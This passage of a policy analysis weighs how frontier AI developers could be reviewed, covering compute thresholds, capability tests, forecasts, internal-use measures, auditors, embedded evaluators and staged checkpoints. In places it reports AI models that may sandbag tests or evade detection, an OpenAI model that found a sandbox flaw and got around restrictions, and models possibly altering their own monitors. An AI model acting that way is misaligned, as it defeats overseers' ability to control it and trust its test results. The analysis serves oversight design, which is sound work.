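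Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that are still above the line. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding $10^{26}$, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

California's law covers Anthropic if any of its models is above the threshold, but most of the law's duties apply only to those models. Anthropic could advance the frontier with a model that took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the law would not require a transparency report at its release or an assessment of its internal use. A competitor that had never trained anything larger would have no duties under the law. New York's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold and have the same gap.

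Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this would impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* compares the threshold with leading models, which it puts at roughly $10^{27}$ operations. Four days later, a disclosure by Anthropic showed that this figure was a poor guide to its own models.

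Sacks is right that a lower threshold covers more companies. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that more than a hundred models would exceed a compute threshold by the end of 2028. But California's revenue test already spares small companies most of the work, and a federal law could do the same.

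Lowering the line would help only for a while. Frontier models may eventually need fewer than $10^{25}$ operations too, while more and more ordinary models exceed it. California's law allows for this by having the state's technology department recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The definition may soon matter more, because the state announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

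The list of 15 agents in the old pathogen policy had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of a compute threshold. Anyone could check whether a virus was on the list, but it didn't include Boston University's hybrid coronavirus. A compute threshold goes out of date more predictably, though. Nobody could have said which virus scientists would alter next, but the compute needed for a given ability tends to fall, so lawmakers could schedule reductions in the threshold in advance.

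### Why compute is still worth counting

A regulator can't test every model, or any model it hasn't heard of, so it needs an easy way to decide which developers to ask for more information. Compute can be estimated before training starts, when there is no model to test, and officials can use it without judging what the model might do. Frontier training is also expensive enough that few companies can do it.

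Mistakes matter less if compute is only a first filter. If a developer whose model crosses the threshold must only notify the regulator and run some tests, it loses some staff time when the model is harmless. If it must stop training, the same mistake could delay it by months. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and light requirements, because later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold but can't catch a dangerous one that is never tested.

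A law could also base its threshold on all the compute a developer uses in a year, rather than in one training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. An annual threshold would catch a company that built frontier models from a series of modest runs, and would include the compute used to train any teacher models that year. Because it would only identify companies, a regulator would still need other triggers to decide which of their models to review.

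### Testing what a model can do

An alternative is to test for the dangerous ability itself. By March 2025, nine of the twelve company safety policies examined in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons, compared with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023.

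The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to measure this. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

Such results can be hard to interpret. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 7 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate is 35 per cent with the model and 20 per cent without it, but with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +42 percentage points. The model might not help, or it might triple a novice's chances. Larger groups would narrow the range but take more time and money, and the developer might change the model before the trial ends.

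Tests can also underestimate a model because the testers haven't found the best way to use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. It warns, too, that a high score on a quick test doesn't prove a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes acts as if it has, as it did with Astra. Caution was justified in that case, but the same rule will sometimes delay a harmless model.

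A model might also hide its abilities. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control includes models that may subtly underperform when told to, and its middle tier includes models that can reliably evade detection. Test results are therefore least trustworthy for the models of most concern. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expect of them.

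Anyone with full access to a model, including a government agency, can run the tests once the model exists, even if it hasn't been released. A rule limited to released models would miss the strongest ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index of general ability, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, according to 机器之心.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text, is available before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on common limits based partly on this number. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

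The first problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

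Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, but customers would hardly care. Making a model look weaker on a broad index of ability is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

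Finally, a limit on loss could push developers towards smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. When Anthropic audited four models that went through post-training together, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest had the best (2.67). This is weak evidence, because the largest model also seemed the most aware of being tested.

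The closest equivalent in the July 2026 pathogen policy is the question of whether research could have "significant negative societal consequences". This question also concerns possible harm rather than a name on a list, and it also depends on the reviewer's judgement. But AI reviewers can give a model a simulated attack and watch what it does, whereas nobody can ethically test an altered virus on people.

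### Forecasting ability before training

A forecast could set off a review before a dangerous model exists. The part that predicts the model's loss can be quite accurate. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, so they can train a few small models and extend the curve to larger ones.

Predicting a model's ability from its loss is much harder. A prediction based on loss alone would have shown no improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR's analysis, the same method would have overestimated OpenAI's progress in 2026, when the loss of the company's models fell four to ten times as fast as before but their general ability did not improve correspondingly faster.

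Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods of predicting how well AI agents would do on tests. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release dates, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. The researchers backtested the methods by using older data to predict results that were already known. Before relying on a developer's forecasts, a regulator could require the developer to backtest its methods in the same way.

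Anthropic has already let a forecast set off one of its safety rules, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of improvement doubles and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

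Anthropic took the second route in its securities filing of 10 November 2026, relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

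A good reason to let expectations set off a review is that test scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, so a trigger that required proof would have gone off late.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing named no future models and didn't say how large the predicted speed-up would be or when it would happen. METR's assessment didn't cover the company's forecasts for future models because of redactions. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a regulator would have had to read the securities filing to learn of the forecast.

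A company's forecast could also change depending on its consequences. Anthropic was describing its prospects to investors, who may welcome fast progress, and no law required it to stop anything as a result. If an official forecast could halt a training run, a company would have a strong reason to forecast slower progress.

The word "expect" in Anthropic's policy is as vague as "reasonably anticipated" was in P3CO, the 2017 pathogen framework. A law could instead specify a probability, an ability and a time frame, such as at least a 10 per cent chance that a model will reach a stated hacking threshold within six months. Developers produce several models a year, so officials would have far more results to learn from than pathogen reviewers had, and could soon see whose forecasts were consistently too low.

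### Counting how staff use a model

The other triggers are about the model itself, but the danger also depends on what staff let it do. A model that can edit its successor's training code is more dangerous than the same model answering questions in a chat window. California's law refers to "extensive" internal use without defining it. A better definition could use four measures:

- the number of staff with access;
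- the permissions the model has, such as reading code, editing it or starting training runs;
- the hours it runs unattended, added up over all its copies;
- the share of the company's AI research that it leads.

A count of staff is the simplest trigger for review and probably the worst on its own. If four researchers leave 300 agents running for a 60-hour weekend, the count is four, but the agents have worked 18,000 unattended hours. A count of unattended hours can also be high without much risk, for example when agents run routine software tests all night.

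The share of research led by AI is closest to what governments worry about, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic based its figure of 26 per cent on its own models' ratings, and another company could define "leads" differently and report half that share for the same work.

Permissions are the trigger that needs the least judgement, because a company's computer systems have to record who or what may use them. Permissions can still mislead, because a model may never use one it has, or may get around a restriction, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it found a flaw in its sandbox.

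A developer can take all these readings from the first day of staff use and update them continuously, but outsiders need the developer's records to take them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing time, including what work it was used for and whether a model was running for staff or customers. Such a log would make it easier to count hours, but it wouldn't show what the model had permission to do.

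Even with accurate counts, a review rule can miss gradual growth. Suppose the law requires a new review whenever staff access or unattended hours rise by more than 50 per cent in a month. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, has approval for 100 staff and 1,000 unattended hours a week. It then increases both by 40 per cent every month. No single increase sets off a review, but after six months about 750 staff have access and the model runs unattended for about 7,500 hours a week.

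Measuring growth from the last approval instead of the last month would solve this. Larkfield's total increase would reach 96 per cent in the second month and trigger the review then. The yearly re-examination in the 2026 pathogen policy would be much too slow here, because growth of 40 per cent a month compounds to a 57-fold increase in a year.

Permissions can add up as well. Larkfield might let one model write training code and a second model approve changes to it. Each permission looks modest, but together the two models could alter the next model without any person seeing the change. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk once an AI system can call on other systems, change their code and start training runs. A trigger should therefore be based on the combined permissions of all the models that work together.

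If every small change required a review, safety researchers would spend their time waiting. A reviewer could instead approve limits in advance, such as use by 500 staff, 5,000 unattended hours a week and a fixed list of permissions, and let the developer operate freely within them. A few permissions should require review even if only one person uses the model, most obviously permission to change a successor's training code, start large training runs or alter the systems that monitor the model.

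## Who should review, and how would anyone know that a developer complied?

A limit on how staff use a model, such as a cap on the hours it runs unattended, is useful only if somebody checks the developer's records and can act when the developer exceeds the limit. The developer's staff, an auditor it hires, outside evaluators working in its offices, or a government agency could do this. The table gives each a rough rating, assuming that each does its job in good faith.

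| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff or internal audit | Weak | Potentially everything | Best knowledge of the company's systems | Minutes to weeks | Only what senior managers or the board allow |
| Hired auditor | Moderate; the client chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Good on procedures, mixed on frontier AI | Often yearly | None, unless a law adds it |
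| Embedded evaluators | Moderate; the company can end the arrangement | Broad, but the company sets the limits | High | Weeks to months | None; they can publish |
| Government agency | Strong towards the developer, weaker towards politicians | Whatever the law allows | Strong on weapons and intelligence, short of AI specialists | Depends on staffing | Can be strong, if a law grants it |

### Reviewers on the payroll

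When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, an employee ended the training run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An outside agency would probably have needed longer just to get the logs. A company's own reviewers are fast and know its systems best, but the managers who want a model finished also decide those reviewers' pay and promotion.

Internal audit reduces this conflict. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and report directly to its board instead of to the managers who run the controls. Banks and listed companies have long had internal audit departments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers what these auditors could examine at an AI developer. Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly because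 users find new tricks and the developer keeps changing the model. Access controls, logs and monitoring change more slowly. Auditors with ordinary computer security experience can check much of this, and can look for the kinds of gaps behind OpenAI's accidents in July and September.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where a chief auditor on the company's staff brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. They also cite a warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the board defers to the chief executive, a critical audit may change nothing, and outsiders may never learn of it.

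### Auditors without a rulebook

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that both sides know. No equivalent standards exist for the risk of losing control of an AI model. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is therefore premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Companies don't make structured safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model could score well on a company's alignment tests just because training taught it to pass them.

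For now, a hired auditor can mainly check whether a company followed its own procedures. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this criticism of the yearly audits in OpenAI's June proposal of the same title. Khan notes that such an audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework and doesn't check whether its public report is complete. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audits would still have some value, because companies do break their own rules, and an auditor who finds a violation gives the board or a regulator something definite to act on.

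In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the administration. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, has given companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is easy to check whether a company has met the deadline, but meeting it is little evidence of a good audit, because a company could do so by paying a firm to inspect its paperwork. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, evaluators who run their own tests and explain their reasoning would be more useful at this stage than auditors who certify compliance.

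### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators cannot check those procedures by testing the model alone.

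METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four companies between 16 February and 16 March. Reviewing a fixed period suits internal use, which has no launch date.

Anthropic went further in September, when Dario Amodei committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access and called on other developers to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides whether information falls into one of them.

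Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. They concentrate on training and internal use, which a review at release misses. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in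 OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.

Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check.

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and other bad behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant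 it. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information in Transluce's report, and its protocols for the four assessors allow a delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw in a monitor, because describing the flaw could help someone exploit it, but it would be less reasonable for a finding that is merely embarrassing. Apollo says OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

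A bigger restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but the public version will cover only released models. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but not regulators or anyone else outside OpenAI.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then at least learn that evidence is missing. Transluce will likewise list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

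*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Both judgements seem fair, because the assessors will see far more than outsiders could in 2025, but six weeks with a few models is not the continuous access that Altman promised.

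Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

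The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and a bank can't remove them. METR's record partly answers the criticism of its independence. Weeks after Gyges wrote, METR published its view that Anthropic's models may already have crossed a warning threshold in July, contrary to the company's report. Social ties might still soften a judgement in ways no reader could detect, which is a good reason to have several evaluators from different backgrounds.

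Redactions are likely to cause more trouble as evaluators get closer to research secrets. Redacted information mattered to the conclusions of METR's report on February and March only in a few places, which the report marks. But METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November assessment of Anthropic's research. Khan proposes a remedy for companies' public safety reports that would also suit evaluators' reports. The developer would file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes about what to remove.

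Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Solaiman added that evaluators who test only the model can overlook the software that turns it into an agent, and good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### Testing against a deadline

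A government agency, unlike the other reviewers, could have a legal right to enter and to stop work. OpenAI's June proposal would give it much less power. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

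Suppose five developers each finish four models a year, and an evaluation takes one team 30 days. Two teams could evaluate about 24 models a year, enough for all 20 if submissions were spread out. But if three developers submitted models in the same week, with a 30-day deadline for review, the third model would be released before anyone had examined it. Competitors often release models close together, so this would happen even if nobody tried to exploit the rule.

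The opposite rule, under which a developer must wait however long the agency takes, could hold up harmless models indefinitely, as NIH did with tuberculosis research. It would also let officials block a model without ever giving a reason. Under either rule, Congress would have to pay for enough evaluators to make missed deadlines rare. Congress could also let the agency extend a deadline once, if the agency gave written reasons that a court could examine.

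Hiring those evaluators will be difficult. The government has classified intelligence, experts on biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers, but according to Khan it lacks access to the models, the most advanced testing methods and the developers' staff. OpenAI suggests that CAISI develop its methods with the companies. Khan sees this as a quick way to fill the gap, though not the only one, and warns that the most technically capable companies could influence a body that keeps revising its standards.

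OpenAI's proposal relies on private assessors for yearly audits, but that industry does not exist yet. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent. This is attractive, but to be independent, the team would need protection from the White House as well as from the developers, since officials have already intervened in how CAISI reports its work.

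Khan warns that if Congress overrode state AI laws before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear while the federal ones could not yet function. Anthropic's own proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. An agency with that power could enforce its findings, but it would need reliable tests even more, because a wrong result could take a product away from millions of people.

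### Noticing a skipped review

A regulator would soon notice an unreviewed product on sale and could just as easily check whether the company had obeyed an order to withdraw it.

Training is harder to see, though a large run needs a lot of hardware. Suppose that each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and the developer wants to finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. It needs about

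$$\frac{10^{26}}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}000$$

chips. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run draws some 45 megawatts for three months. Chip sales, building permits and electricity contracts would all help a regulator find a site of that size.

Physical clues would not reveal what the chips are doing. The same data centre could be training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. The clues also become weaker as training gets more efficient. A run of $10^{25}$ operations would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which a company could easily fit into a large data centre. A regulator can use physical evidence to find out who can train frontier models, but it needs the company's records to know whether a run has started or whether the company obeyed an order to stop.

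Internal use leaves almost no trace outside the company. A few hundred agents running over a weekend hardly change the electricity bill, and no customer notices them. A regulator has to learn about internal use from the company's reports, an employee or an inspector.

Reports are the cheapest source and the easiest to distort. They can also arrive nearly two years late, as one of EcoHealth's did.

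Employees know much more, but they take a personal risk by speaking, and a vague law increases that risk. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal ties whistleblower protection to "severe risk" without defining the term. An engineer who sees a model edit its own monitoring system would have to guess whether a court would later call that severe. A safer law would protect any employee who reports, in good faith, a suspected breach of a review requirement.

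Inspectors can check a random sample of a developer's records instead of reading them all. Suppose a developer may run a model unattended for up to 5,000 hours a week, and an inspector checks 13 randomly chosen weeks each year. If the developer exceeds the limit in one week, the inspector has a 25 per cent chance of finding out. If it exceeds the limit in eight weeks, the chance is about 92 per cent. Random checks will usually catch repeated violations, but they will probably miss a single one, even if it is dangerous. They work only if the records are complete, so the developer should be unable to edit the records afterwards, and the inspector should occasionally compare them with the computers themselves.

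An order to stop internal use has the same problem as the original rule, because only somebody inside the company can confirm that staff have lost access. Embedded evaluators could do this if their contract or the law let them report to the government. The company could also build its systems so that the most dangerous permissions, such as changing a successor's training code, don't work until the reviewer approves them.

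### Leverage without grants

The US enforces its pathogen research policy mostly through federal funding. A scientist who applies for a grant has to describe the experiment in advance and report on it later, so the agency learns about the work without having to look for it. The agency can often stop the work by withdrawing the grant. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so the government receives no application describing the work and has no grant to withdraw. Frontier AI developers are more like the privately funded laboratories that mostly escaped pathogen review.

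The government could instead refuse to buy from a developer that won't accept review. It can do this without waiting for a new law, and OpenAI's proposal includes such a condition. But a company with billions of dollars in other revenue can give up a federal contract more easily than a university laboratory can give up a grant it may need to stay open. The pressure would be weakest on a company that sold little to the government and kept its best model for its own researchers.

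Export law was much more forceful in June, when a Commerce Department letter took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours. But the letter barred only foreign nationals from using the model, so a developer with enough American researchers could have obeyed a similar letter and kept using its model to build the next one.

The accord and the embedded evaluators both depend on companies' consent. They are quick to set up and easy to adjust, but a company can withdraw when review becomes most inconvenient. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators financially independent of the companies, but they would still need a legal right to stay.

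Only legislation can give reviewers that right at every developer, whatever its customers or nationality. A licensing law would go furthest, because working without permission would be illegal and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. A law can also rely on penalties if they are large enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $10 million a day. That is nearly three-quarters of the average daily revenue of a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, but a company with ten times the revenue might decide that finishing an important model was worth a few weeks of fines.

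## Should there be one checkpoint or several?

Even if Congress gave government reviewers the right to stop work, the government could hire only a limited number of them. Each extra checkpoint takes reviewers away from the others and makes developers wait again, so it needs to prevent enough additional harm to justify the lost reviewers and the delay.

Suppose that unreviewed models would cause 100 units of harm: 10 during training, 30 during internal use and 60 after release. A gate catches some of the dangerous models that reach it, and stops them from doing harm at that stage or any later one:

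$$\text{harm prevented} = \text{chance of catching a dangerous model} \times \text{harm from that stage onward}$$

There is more harm left to prevent at an early gate, but reviewers know less about the model then. Suppose 100 units of harm are still preventable before training, 90 before internal use and 60 before release, and reviewers' chances of catching a dangerous model at those points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A single gate would then prevent, on average, 0.2 × 100 = 20 units if placed before training, 0.5 × 90 = 45 if placed before internal use, or 0.7 × 60 = 42 if placed before release.

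With all three gates, a dangerous model does harm after release only if every gate misses it. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the gates prevent 88 per cent of the harm after release. They also prevent 60 per cent of the harm during internal use and 20 per cent during training:

$$(0.2 \times 10) + (0.6 \times 30) + (0.88 \times 60) = 72.8$$

The table repeats the calculation for a world where release causes more of the harm.

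| Gates | Prevented if harm splits 10, 30, 60 | Prevented if harm splits 5, 15, 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 20 | 20 |
| Internal use only | 45 | 47.5 |
| Release only | 42 | 56 |
| Internal use and release | 66 | 75.5 |
| All three | 72.8 | 80.4 |

All these inputs are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the calculation shows which disagreements matter. At these catch rates, release becomes the best single gate once it accounts for more than two and a half times as much harm as internal use. People who mostly fear strangers using a model to hack or build weapons may well expect a higher ratio, while those who mostly fear a model tampering with its successor will expect a lower one.

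The best single gate also depends on the catch rates. With the original split of harm, it would be release if reviewers there caught 76 per cent of dangerous models instead of 70, and nobody can estimate catch rates precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

More gates always look better in this calculation because it leaves out their drawbacks. The size of the advantage depends on whether the gates miss the same models. In the worst case, each gate catches only models that every later gate would have caught too. The three gates then prevent 59 units instead of 73, and their advantage over the best single gate falls by half, from about 28 units to 14.

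If every checkpoint relies on the same tests, they will probably miss the same problems. OpenAI's long-running model passed the company's tests and then evaded restrictions when staff used it. A second review that repeated those tests would have passed it again. Additional checkpoints are more useful if each collects different evidence, such as attempts to break the sandbox before training, records of staff use before wider access, and outsiders' attacks on the finished safeguards before release.

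The calculation also undervalues a gate before training, because it assumes that reviewers would try to spot dangerous models. They could instead inspect only containment and security. These inspections would not reduce harm at later stages, but if they prevented half of the accidents and thefts during training, they would save 5 units. Adding gates at internal use and release would bring the total to 71, nearly as much as with three full gates, and nobody would have to predict what the model could do.

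### The six weeks before Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the timing of a review depends on the event that triggers it. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after its own alignment review, and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give both dates in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

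President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary 30-day review only in June. If a review of the same length had ended with the announcement of Mythos Preview, it would have begun on 8 March, when staff had already been using the model for 12 days. Under the leaked framework, companies are asked to limit employees' access during a review, so Anthropic would have had to take back access it had just given.

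However, the order counts back from a model's first release to trusted partners, not from its announcement. *LessWrong* users have argued over which of these events counts as deployment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the site, quotes Anthropic's statement on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". If partners started more than 12 days before the announcement, the window opened before internal use began. A start three weeks before the announcement, for example, would mean that the window opened on 15 February, nine days before staff got the model.

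So review under the same rule could have begun before or after internal use, depending on when Anthropic's partners received the model. Even if counted back from the announcement, the 90-day window in an earlier draft of the order would have opened on 7 January, almost seven weeks before internal use. Anthropic could have declined to take part under any of these versions, so none would have been a mandatory checkpoint.

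A review window that counts back from release also covers very different shares of internal use for different models. For Mythos Preview, the 30 days before the announcement would have covered about 70 per cent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, so a 30-day window would have covered roughly 17 per cent, and review would have started about five months after internal use began. Delaney and colleagues think these internal periods have probably become shorter since GPT-4, but their exact length is often unknown. METR got access to GPT-5 three weeks before its release, though OpenAI may have been testing it for longer.

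Some models may never be released. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff "heavily used", according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, that Anthropic intended Model 2 only for internal use. In the invented calculation, such a model would cause none of the 60 units of harm that occur after release, so a release gate would prevent nothing. A gate before internal use would still prevent 15 units.

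### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI already reviews its own models more than once. Under the procedure it published on 18 November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company relies on four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. According to 日本時事新聞, the relative importance of these protections changes from stage to stage.

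During research, isolation and monitoring matter most, because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolation so that staff can find its weaknesses. The system that stops a model within 35 seconds works on the computers that produce the model's output, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function into a program. If the stopping system fails, the models' output stops too.

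When a model moves into internal use, other protections replace isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI applies the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that it applies for customers. By default, staff who use its coding assistant must also let an automatic reviewer check risky actions and send them back. Monitoring focuses on signs that the model is sending confidential data somewhere it shouldn't.

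Before release, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour and safeguards again, using automated attacks and, for its most capable models, outside testers. It also goes back over the warnings its monitors raised during internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. An advantage of having several reviews is that each can use evidence from the stage before. After release, investigators can combine information from several accounts to find customers who are misusing the model.

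A single review would have to judge protections that the developer hasn't used yet or has already removed. A reviewer before training can't test filters that haven't been built yet, and a reviewer at release can inspect the sandbox the model was in months earlier only through records.

The procedure also gives a reason to doubt that harm always grows from stage to stage, as it does in the invented calculation. OpenAI says its research sometimes uses much larger set-ups than its public products do, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such an internal experiment could be riskier than letting a customer use one copy of the same model.

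OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards earlier for more dangerous models. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A law could similarly set one checkpoint for most frontier models and add earlier ones for the most dangerous. But a developer may learn that a model needed an earlier checkpoint only after the model has passed that point. Astra was already in development when OpenAI found that it might be Critical.

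### Permits for reactors, trials for drugs

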